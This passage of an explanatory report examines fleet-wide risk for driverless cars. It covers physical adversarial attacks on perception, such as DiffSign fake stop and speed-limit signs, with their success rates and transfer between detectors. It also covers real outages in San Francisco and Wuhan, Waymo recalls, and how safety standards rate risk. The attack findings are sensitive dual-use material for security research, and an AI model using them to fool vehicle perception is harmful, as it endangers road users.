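| YOLOv4 | 64% | 79% |
| YOLOv11 | 81% | 84% |
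| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 98% | 100% |
| DETR | 99% | 42% |
| SSD | Not tested | 82% |

A fake from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked on 98.6% of edited images with the detector used to develop it, but averaged 17% across all eight detectors. DiffSign averaged 82.7%, so its success on production cars is probably due partly to better transfer between detectors, as well as to the cars' memory. The results for DETR show how much a success rate can depend on the test. The printed poster faced the camera directly, while the edited images varied in size, rotation and background.

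The 14.6% success rate given earlier for false Chinese speed limit signs came from a version of DiffSign without a step that adapts it to unfamiliar signs. With that step, the rate rose to between 66% and 83%, depending on the method.

The false stop sign fooled YOLOv5 in 47.8% of video frames at night, compared with 85.4% in sunshine. The drop may make little difference in a car that remembers a sign after detecting it once. With ten independent chances at 47.8% each, the sign would still fool the car on more than 99% of passes.

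A false sign on a dashboard doesn't prove that the car would brake. In a simulator, the car stopped for DiffSign's fake stop sign in all ten runs, but never for any of three older fakes. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to distance. The software recognized the fake from *Seeing isn't Believing* only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision, but it recognized DiffSign from as far as 30 metres. The formula for faking a sign doesn't account for distance, because it counts a late detection as a success.

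The simulated stops and the 97% rate come from different signs and different software, so together they don't show that a production car would stop for a false stop sign. The 97% also can't be compared directly with the earlier 6.67%, because the cars, signs and attacks were all different. The DiffSign paper acknowledges that the two commercial systems and two types of sign it tested may not be representative, and that it can't explain why the attack transfers so well.

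A company might struggle to fix this weakness quickly. The researchers tried three programs that look for suspicious patches. The one that stopped the most attacks still let 44% through, and it cut detection of genuine signs to 4%. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of attacks through. Removing the poster would be simpler, but someone would have to notice it first. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign images showed a real sign, and 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life. The poster might therefore seem odd to many passers-by, but they would have little reason to connect it with a braking car.

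### Physical tests from 2026

Several newer experiments use real objects but do not test a production car's perception software. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes a test in which researchers covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern, filmed it with their own cameras, and measured how often research models missed it. The Audi was the object to be detected, so the experiment did not test Audi's own software.

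*Beyond Crash* (2026) examines attacks that try to steer an automated vehicle along a route the attacker has chosen. It tests them on two driving agents in simulation and on a physical vehicle on two indoor tracks. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports that misleading text affected a small robotic car inside a university building, in both good and bad lighting. These experiments cover more of the driving task than a dashboard test does, because the vehicle acts on what it perceives, but they don't provide a success rate for any production car.

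### How much three or ten runs can show

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier tests on production cars had tried each attack only once. Three runs still leave a wide range of possible success rates. An attack with a true success rate of 37% has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Three successes therefore show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 37%, and three failures show only that it is below 63%. Ten successes in ten runs would raise the lower limit to 74%.

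For an attack that works, this uncertainty has a limited effect on the expected number of crashes. In the earlier example of one site with 300 passes a day, a success rate of 90% gave 0.81 expected crashes in three days. A rate of 37% would give 0.33, and a rate of 100% would give 0.9. The number of crashes per successful attack is much less certain than the success rate.

Three failures in a row do not rule out a dangerous attack. An attack that fools 63% of passing cars would have a 5% chance of failing three times in a row, yet would cause 0.57 expected crashes at the same site. The 28 unsuccessful combinations provide better evidence when taken together. If their 84 runs were independent, they limit the average true success rate across those combinations to roughly 3.5%, although one or two combinations could still have a much higher rate.

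The runs were probably not fully independent. Each set used the same car and the same altered sign in similar light, so anything unusual about that setup would have affected all three results. More runs on the same afternoon would measure the success rate for that setup more precisely, but would provide little evidence about rain, heavy traffic or another copy of the sign.

### From one car to a fleet

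None of these road tests reports results for several cars of the same model, but the argument about fleets depends on how a thousand copies respond to an attack that fools one of them. If the only car tested is vulnerable, the same calculation shows with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of cars of that model are vulnerable. Showing at the same confidence that at least 90% are vulnerable would require testing 29 randomly chosen cars and fooling all of them.

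That calculation ignores the cars' shared software. Because of it, an attack that worked on every run is unlikely to fool only one car in twenty. A more realistic doubt is that the cars may differ in software version or cameras. Driving several cars with known software versions past the same altered sign could settle much of this.

None of the tests on production systems covered a driverless taxi either. UC Irvine mentions Waymo's more than 150,000 weekly rides in its announcement of the four-car study, but only to show how common automated driving had become. The cars in that study were consumer models, with a driver who could notice a missed stop sign and brake. A robotaxi has no such driver, though its stored map may make up for a hidden sign. The map is less useful against fake signs, because the car also has to obey real temporary signs that aren't on the map yet.

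A robotaxi company also owns all its cars, so an attacker can't rent one for private tests as he could with a consumer model. He would have to rely more on attacks developed against other software also working on the robotaxi's. Evidence from consumer cars suggests that this would make hiding a sign much harder, but perhaps have much less effect on faking one.

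## Observed failures that spread across real fleets

Driverless fleets have had several failures that each affected many cars on the same day. These followed a power cut, a suspected system failure, floods and road construction, and none was a perception attack. They still show how identical cars behave when they meet the same unusual situation, and how quickly a company responds when there is no attacker.

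### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company had more than 2,500 cars nationwide, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), so up to a third of its fleet drove through the same blackout.

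The cars handled most of the dark traffic lights correctly. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment.

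The checks caused few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly six hours after the first lights went out.

Such a backlog can appear suddenly once requests arrive faster than the remote staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, every car gets a prompt answer. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to answer. If requests then fall back to eight a minute, the staff need another hour to catch up. These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators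 to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

The city's records also show that problems continued after the suspension. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending the service stopped new trips, but the cars already out still had to drive through the same streets to park or return to a depot.

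A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, a harm that crash rates don't count. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Stopped cars also blocked public transit vehicles in seven incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its responses on the hotline.

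The failure spread because many cars met the same scene, their identical software used the same rule for when to request help, and all their requests went to one team. It did not require any car to misperceive anything. Fortune (2025) quoted Koopman, the safety engineer who described the limits of mileage calculations, as calling it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the two overlap, since the rule that produced the requests was part of the software. Waymo's repairs covered both operations and software. By the end of January 2026, it had an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of these requests.

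Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. There were almost two stops per car, although SFCTA's summary describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, as if each stop involved a different car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve cars in about 63 cases. Waymo points out that the total also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. The city cannot check this because it lacks the detailed data on where the stops happened and how long they lasted.

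Heavy traffic, like a blackout, can strand cars in groups. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), but nobody reported injuries.

### Stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police said that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure.

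Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars had stopped. The doors still opened, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

In July, the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 published a more specific explanation in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). According to the article, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that stopped each car where it was. It reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped and that several following vehicles could not avoid rear-ending them.

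Much of this remains unconfirmed. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation, but Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). One passenger recalled that customer service had blamed a network fault, which fits the lost-connection explanation but does not prove it. The exact number of cars and collisions is also uncertain, and it is unclear whether other cars kept going and, if so, why. The Wuhan fleet had more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, according to Caixin Global's summary, but many may have been parked that evening.

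If the lost connection was the cause, Wuhan is the closest case to an entire group of cars failing at once. In San Francisco, cars reached dark intersections one after another, so Waymo had some time to react. In Wuhan, losing one shared service would have stopped all the connected cars almost simultaneously, before any response could help. It would also have prevented the cars from receiving new instructions from the cloud, which is the usual way of fixing them.

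Stopping in place can be a sensible precaution for one car with a fault on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping on a city's ring roads create a different hazard, which a test of one car would not reveal. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own.

The response lasted much longer than the stoppage. Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day and resumed only in August, in outlying districts. According to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, China also stopped issuing new licences for automated vehicles, which affected companies whose cars had kept running. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that authorizations were in force again.

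### Cars that drove into freeway work zones

Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones come closest to a shared error in perception or planning. The failures began in Phoenix, where one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, the seven cars described earlier drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

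These 13 entries happened on three days. If each had fallen on a random day between 11 April and 18 May, they would have been spread over about 11 days on average. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for part of that time, but even with only 15 days of freeway driving, the average would be about nine. The entries probably cluster because a road crew closes certain lanes on a certain day, and many cars from the same fleet then approach that closure. An altered sign would produce clustered failures in the same way.

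The clusters support the claim that identical copies respond alike, with evidence from real cars in normal service. The degree of similarity is unknown, because NHTSA's recall report does not give the number of cars that handled the same closures correctly. Seven failures among eight cars would mean nearly identical behavior, while seven among 700 would mean that small differences in position, timing or traffic mattered a great deal. The list may also be incomplete, since Waymo's account mentions "other events" without describing them.

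The cause is equally unclear. Waymo said the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Its fix improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone, which suggests that both problems played a part. The recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, the ones that can drive on freeways without a human driver.

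The problem continued after the repair. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a second freeway. California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated entries into work zones despite the earlier corrections. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the ban stays until Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

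Waymo's nationwide withdrawal from freeways affected five of its 13 operating areas, from California to Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The precaution was reasonable because nobody could assume that the cars in Miami would have done better than those near San Francisco.

### How long the repairs took

Three other recalls, including the school-bus case described earlier, provide a comparison. The flooded-road recall covered 3,791 cars and followed one event, in which an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road but only slowed down. The oldest recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 cars because their software had led to collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

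| Fault | Recorded events | Time from first recorded event to a fix on every car |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, from December 2022 | 16 collisions, no injuries | About two years |
| Stopped school buses, from September 2025 | 12 citations | 53 days |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | 1 empty car drove on at reduced speed | Restriction the same day, final remedy unfinished after 16 days |
| Freeway work zones, from April 2026 | At least 13 entries, no crashes or injuries listed | 79 days, with further entries later |

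The recall dates are a poor guide to response times. Waymo finished installing the software for gates and chains in December 2024, but decided on the recall the following May to meet its reporting duties. The two-year figure also needs some care, because Waymo had identified these collisions as a weakness before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024 and made several improvements before the final release. Still, NHTSA knew of only seven collisions in nearly 17 months, and an error that infrequent may be hard to distinguish from unrelated accidents.

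Restricting where cars drive was usually much faster than repairing their software. According to NHTSA's recall report, after the flooded-road event Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all its cars away from risky roads, starting the same day. After the seven entries in the Bay Area, Waymo's safety committee met and restricted freeway driving the next day, but the repaired software did not reach every car until 29 June, 42 days after the entries.

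This difference could decide how much harm an attack campaign does. The busy site in the earlier example, with 300 passes a day, would have an expected 0.27 crashes per day. A company that rerouted its cars after one day would expect about 0.3 crashes. If it kept driving past the site until it had a software repair 79 days later, it would expect about 21. The company can also reroute its cars without understanding why the sign fools them, as long as it knows where the sign is.

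Waymo could decide where to restrict driving during floods relatively easily because it could use weather information, but its precautions still had limits. On 18 November 2026, several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The April recall had concerned higher-speed roads, so this may have been a separate weakness. There is no forecast for altered signs, so the company would have to discover them from the behavior of its own cars.

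### One flaw and one repair for every car

Shared software also makes repairs easier. Waymo's work-zone update reached the fleet within two weeks, faster than anyone could correct the habits of nearly 3,900 human drivers.

Flaws also show up sooner in a large fleet. Suppose each car in the example fleet encounters a certain kind of dangerous situation once every ten years. Across 4,000 cars, that is about 400 times a year, or slightly more than once a day. The company could see the problem within days and correct it in every car before most of them had encountered the situation. A single driver who made the same mistake might learn from it, but that wouldn't help other drivers.

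Suppose instead that four companies with different software each owned 1,000 of these cars. A flaw in one company's software might affect only a quarter of the cars. But that company would encounter the situation about once every four days instead of once a day, and its repair would protect only its own 1,000 cars. Shared software may well be better for ordinary faults that do little harm each time, because it speeds up learning and repair, but limiting how many cars can fail together matters more for a fault that could kill many people before anyone understands it.

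The benefit depends on the quality of the repair. An incomplete repair leaves every car with the same remaining weakness, and a faulty one can give every car a new weakness. A gradual rollout reduces the risk from a faulty repair but leaves the old flaw on the road for longer. Waymo took 49 days to update its whole fleet with the software for gates and chains, and the last of the 16 collisions happened during that period. The recall report does not include that car's software version.

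Operational measures such as keeping every car off the freeways immediately remove the danger from freeway work zones, whatever the cause. But they also take away a service that many people use, which an attacker might want. If a few strange incidents are enough to make a company withdraw its whole fleet, an attacker can cause widespread disruption without injuring anyone.

### How an attack would differ

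These events give a reasonable idea of how companies respond to visible problems that nobody is trying to hide. The San Francisco blackout was citywide news, and construction crews notice a robotaxi in a closed lane. A car that obeys a false speed limit and then drives on may log nothing unusual except a few seconds of braking. The observed response times could therefore underestimate how long companies would take to respond to a well-hidden attack. They could also overestimate the response time for a crude one, since a sign covered in strange stickers is easy to remove once someone finds it.

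Unlike attackers, road crews also aren't trying to defeat Waymo's software. Even so, its cars entered closed lanes again after an operational fix in April and a software fix in June. An attack wouldn't necessarily be harder to fix, because work zones vary enormously, while a company can photograph a single printed pattern and train its software against it. However, the attacker can then print a different pattern.

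The low number of injuries is also weak evidence that attacks would injure few people, because nobody chose the time and place of these failures to make them dangerous.

Waymo declined to give staffing figures for its remote team, so outsiders can't calculate how many altered signs would overload the team as the blackout did. Waymo designed its new alert for sudden rises in requests for dark traffic lights, so the alert's value against other causes depends on how widely the company applies the idea.

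None of the police statements, city records or recall reports on these events attributes a failure to a perception attack or confirms one against a driverless fleet. But these documents were not designed to identify such attacks and could easily omit one that did no visible harm. The cause field is blank in the flooded-road and work-zone recall reports, and San Francisco's staff recorded stopped cars only when their emergency duties allowed it.

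Driverless fleets are so new that a clean record would also be weak evidence about the future. By the formula used earlier for attack-free years, five full years without a campaign would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of one had been below about 45%.

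## What safety standards and regulations count

Baidu and Waymo restricted whole fleets after the failures in Wuhan and on California's freeways. But a maker has to decide that its cars are safe enough before they go on the road, and the standards it follows influence which losses it counts.

Seven texts matter most. The United Nations (UN) rules on automated driving and China's mandatory standard cover the whole driving system. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, describes what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 cover cybersecurity. EVITA, a European research project that ended in 2011, produced an older method of rating attacks, which no law requires.

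| Text | Unit in which it counts risk | Must the maker analyse shared causes across vehicles? | Does severity rise with the number of vehicles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN automated driving rules | A type of vehicle, with no numerical rate | A recovery plan for fleet-level failures is only a proposal | No numerical scale |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | A type of vehicle, compared with a qualified and attentive driver | Not among the standard's four published areas | Not among them either |
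| UL 4600 | Whatever unit the maker can justify | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case |
| ISO 26262 | A dangerous event in one vehicle; hardware failures per hour | No, only between parts of one vehicle | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A harmful outcome for road users | Not explicitly | No, unless the company adds its own category |
| UN Regulation 155 | A type of vehicle | Partly, through threats to shared servers | No numerical scale |
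| EVITA | The outcome of an attack | Not as a separate step | Yes, by one class |

### The UN rules of June 2026

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, and each government decides how much of the regulation to put into national law. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not in force yet. In a notice issued on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

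Both texts put three main duties on the maker. It must run a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to daily use. It must write a safety case. It must also monitor its cars on the road and report certain events to the authorities. One of the drafting group's chairs explained that the rules rely more on these duties than on pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The law firm Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft, according to its analysis *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

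The cars must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objected that the draft neither defined how well such a driver performs nor explained how a maker could show that its cars met that standard. Britain proposed guidance under which each maker would explain its own method. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal allows both comparison with a model driver and methods based on how the car behaves. A maker could therefore use a per-mile rate but wouldn't have to.

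Each method uses a single driver as the comparison. A fleet could be as safe as that driver on every ordinary trip and still fail in many vehicles at once, causing a loss that no single driver could.

Regulation could account for fleet-wide failure through the meaning of "unreasonable risk". SAE, an engineers' organisation, proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In the earlier example of a 1-in-20 yearly chance of a campaign that kills 16 people, the result depends on what the analyst treats as one event. Counting each crash separately gives a severity of one death and a frequency of 0.8 a year, while counting the whole campaign as one event gives a severity of 16 deaths and a frequency of once in 20 years. Both average 0.8 deaths a year, but a regulator can see only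 from the second that 16 people could die within days.

In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a guidance document to accompany the rules, and it revised the document in November. The guidance covers critical situations, failures, the structure of a safety case and monitoring after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It isn't binding, as *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, notes. The November revision adds that a car driving in "real time" may combine its sensor data with other information, such as a map, which helps when signs are hidden.

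The draft rules also forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic. In the same set of summaries as SAE's, Britain proposes explaining this in terms of normal interactions where other drivers have to adjust their speed, such as when a car joins a main road or waits to turn. A hundred cars stopping across a city is a different problem, though the disruption from each car might look modest on its own.

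### China's standard

China's GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and a year later for all types, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and cars that need no human driver in certain areas. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reported that the system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same driving. This requirement is very close to the UN benchmark, and China told the UN working party in January that its national rule built on the UN draft.

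Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists four areas of requirements: safety management over the product's life, driving ability, communication with users, and testing. An outside organisation must confirm the maker's claims in simulation, on a test track and on the road.

The June draft reportedly required cars to handle a lost connection on their own, but it is unconfirmed whether the final standard kept that requirement. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text, but rules on remote assistance might not require a car to manage without it.

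Under the rules on emergency stops, a car that needs no human driver must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its own lane, depending on how serious the failure is. If a shared fault were serious enough to justify stopping in the lane, every car in a fleet could comply with the standard by stopping where it was, and together they could block the main roads.

Some local Chinese rules come closer to dealing with many failures at once. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes measures that Shanghai introduced in October 2026 for driverless cars in tests and demonstrations. The company must send staff to a stranded car within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer for each car, or one for up to three cars with special approval. The example fleet of 4,000 cars would therefore need at least 1,334 officers on duty when all its cars were on the road. If 100 cars stopped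 together, the company would have to send staff to all of them within 15 minutes. The rules are written for individual cars and don't limit how many can fail, but a company can't meet them in a mass failure without planning for one.

### Shared causes inside one car

ISO 26262 has the most developed treatment of shared causes of failure in ordinary car engineering, but it covers only those within a single vehicle. Engineers list the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how strict the development process must be. An event that could kill many people gets the same severity rating as one that could kill one person, because any death is already in the top class.

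The standard also excludes fleet size from the second rating. Engineers must assume that every vehicle has the system, so a maker can't claim a lower risk because it sells only a few. This sensibly protects the people in those few cars, but it also means that a fleet of ten cars gets the same rating as one of ten thousand.

The standard's usual target for its strictest class is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. The example fleet drives 8 million hours a year at an average of 25 mph, so at the target rate each safety function would have one such failure across the fleet every 12.5 years. These failures have causes such as a worn-out chip and normally affect one car at a time. The standard sets no equivalent target for software, because every copy of the same software fails whenever it meets the conditions that trigger a fault.

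Dependent-failure analysis looks for causes that could disable two parts meant to back each other up. A camera and a lidar might share a power supply, for example, or two computers might run the same faulty program. The beta-factor model describes this problem. Two cars in a fleet also run the same program, but ISO 26262 does not treat them as backups for each other, so the analysis does not cover the software they share. No technical obstacle prevents a company from applying the same analysis to whole cars.

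A car that misreads an altered sign may have no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from the limits of a system that works as designed, but it leaves deliberate attacks to the security standards.

### Safety cases, and who writes them

UL 4600 leaves more room for a fleet-level argument. Its main author was Koopman, the safety engineer quoted earlier. The standard requires a safety case and measurements that can show when a claim in that case is no longer true on the road. It does not set an acceptable number of deaths. A company can add a claim about how many cars could misread one altered sign before staff respond, or it can rely mainly on a per-mile rate if an assessor accepts its reasoning.

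When official and technical texts do offer a calculation, it is usually a rate. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* lists computed collision rates as an example of how to validate a system, and covers cybersecurity monitoring in a separate section. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give one death per 10 million hours as an indicative criterion, which is 0.8 deaths a year for the example fleet. The fleet would have the same average if it had no ordinary deaths but a 1-in-20 chance each year of an attack campaign that killed 16 people.

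A fleet-level claim also needs information that the manufacturer may not have. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes that the manufacturer provide a safety case for the type of vehicle and the operator provide one for its deployment. The operator knows how many cars pass a given junction, how many remote staff are on duty and how quickly it can reroute the fleet. These are most of the inputs to the campaign formula, so the formula fits naturally in the operator's safety case. The operator would still need the manufacturer's test results to know how often an attack works.

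Britain has suggested ways to approve an automated driving system as a separate unit, which a supplier could sell to several car makers. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments among the benefits, and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. One approved unit could put the same perception stack into several brands, but the authority would also have a record of which cars shared it. That record would be useful if someone found an attack that worked on one brand.

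### What the security rules add

Altered signs fit better under cybersecurity, which assumes an attacker. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system before they can get a vehicle type approved. They must assess threats, test their protections, monitor vehicles already in use for attacks, respond to those attacks, and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

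An annex to the regulation lists threats that every maker must consider. One is an attack that disables a central server on which vehicles depend, so the regulation covers one way many cars could fail together. Another is false satellite navigation messages. The annex does not name altered road signs, but makers must also consider any other relevant risk, and a company could hardly argue that altered signs are irrelevant given the published tests on production cars.

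ISO/SAE 21434 describes a method called threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, describe the resulting harm, and rate its impact on safety, money, the car's operation and privacy. They then work out how an attacker could cause that harm and how feasible the attack would be. The impact and feasibility together give a risk value, which the company uses to decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

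The safety rating uses the same classes of injury as ISO 26262. A possible death is rated "severe" whether the attack works on one car or the whole fleet. A company may add its own impact categories, including one for the number of vehicles affected, but the standard does not require it.

### Rating one altered sign

EVITA puts an attack in a higher severity class when it affects several vehicles instead of one. Light injuries move from S1 to S2, severe injuries from S2 to S3, and possible deaths from S3 to S4, the highest class.

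Suppose, for illustration, that someone alters a stop sign so that a driverless fleet no longer detects it. ISO/SAE 21434 offers several ways to rate how feasible such an attack is. One of them scores the same five factors as EVITA, and a low total means the attack is easy.

| Factor | Assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Up to one month | 4 |
| Skill | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public information only | 0 |
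| Access | Easy, since the sign is by a public road | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 11 |

A total of 11 gives the highest of four feasibility classes in ISO/SAE 21434 and the second highest of five likelihood classes in EVITA. EVITA also rates how well people could avoid the accident, which is assumed here to be very difficult, the third of four classes, because the robotaxi has no driver and only people on the crossing road can react. The table also includes a second attack, in which a false speed limit makes cars brake suddenly and causes light injuries. This attack is as easy to carry out as the first, and the resulting accident is as hard to avoid. The ISO/SAE risk values come from the standard's example matrix, which runs from 1 to 5, and EVITA's risk scale runs from R0 to R7+.

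| Possible result | ISO/SAE 21434 | EVITA |
|---|---|---|
| Death, one car affected | Severe, risk 5 | S3, risk R6 |
| Deaths, several cars affected | Severe, risk 5 | S4, risk R7 |
| Light injuries, one car affected | Moderate, risk 3 | S1, risk R4 |
| Light injuries, several cars affected | Moderate, risk 3 | S2, risk R5 |

The missing fleet dimension may make little practical difference for the hidden stop sign, because one possible death already produces the maximum risk under ISO/SAE 21434 and the company has to take the attack seriously. It matters more for the false speed limit, or for an attack that only makes cars stop. A company could reasonably accept a moderate risk to one car, but the same decision applies to every car with that software.

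EVITA's extra class is also very coarse, since two fatal crashes and two thousand are both rated S4. Engineers can use the method to decide to deal with a fleet-wide attack first, but it doesn't set a limit on how many cars such an attack could acceptably affect.

The scores are sensitive to the assumptions. If the attacker needed confidential knowledge of the car, the total would rise to 18, and the risk from deaths in several cars would fall to 4 under ISO/SAE 21434 and R6 under EVITA. If someone published a working design that a layman could print in a day, the total would drop to 1. The risk would then rise to R7+ under EVITA but stay at 5 under ISO/SAE 21434.

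### Do the existing powers make a fleet limit unnecessary?

Defenders of present practice could argue that fleets don't need their own numerical limit, and most of their argument is reasonable, though some parts are stronger than others. They could say that security management makes companies look for new attacks, monitoring reveals the ones they missed, and authorities can order a repair or take every car off the road. They could add that a limit would depend on how often attacks occur, which nobody knows.

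The strongest part of these rules is the power to intervene, which already applies to whole fleets, as Waymo's recalls and freeway ban showed. China's draft traffic law would let authorities require recalls and suspend or prohibit an automated driving system that presents a safety risk. Britain has asked the UN group to define "remote termination", which disables the automated driving features until someone lifts the order. Remote termination could stop an attack campaign quickly, but only after someone had noticed the campaign and decided that it justified stopping the fleet.

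An attack campaign is harder to notice. The US Department of Transportation justifies its crash-reporting order by saying that the reports may show common patterns or systematic problems. But in the earlier example, one altered sign fools 810 cars in three days, and there is a 44% chance that none of them crashes, in which case a crash-reporting system would receive no reports. The draft UN rules that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation reviewed also based important reporting thresholds on harm, such as whether someone needed medical attention or a car needed towing. The Alliance considered these thresholds too broad because they could capture trivial injuries and minor sensor damage, but they may miss an attack campaign that fools many cars without causing harm.

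The European Commission has proposed adding measurements of near misses and risky behaviour to the monitoring rules. It tested some of them on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Measuring that distance could help reveal a false sign that makes cars brake in traffic, but not a hidden stop sign that a car runs on an empty road. The company would also need to compare reports by location to see that they came from one place.

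Once a company notices the problem, the standards and regulations set no firm deadline for responding. Under UN Regulation 155, the company should deal with threats in a reasonable time, which could mean a day for a rerouting order or several weeks for new software. Diagnosis may take longer for cars that use one neural network for the whole driving task. Japan told the UN group in October that such systems make it difficult to find the root cause of an accident.

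UN Regulation 155 doesn't apply to cars in the United States, which has not joined the 1958 treaty. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 treaty are expected to start a domestic process after a global regulation passes, but can give reasons for not adopting it. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance and fleet monitoring, and is taking comments until July 2027.

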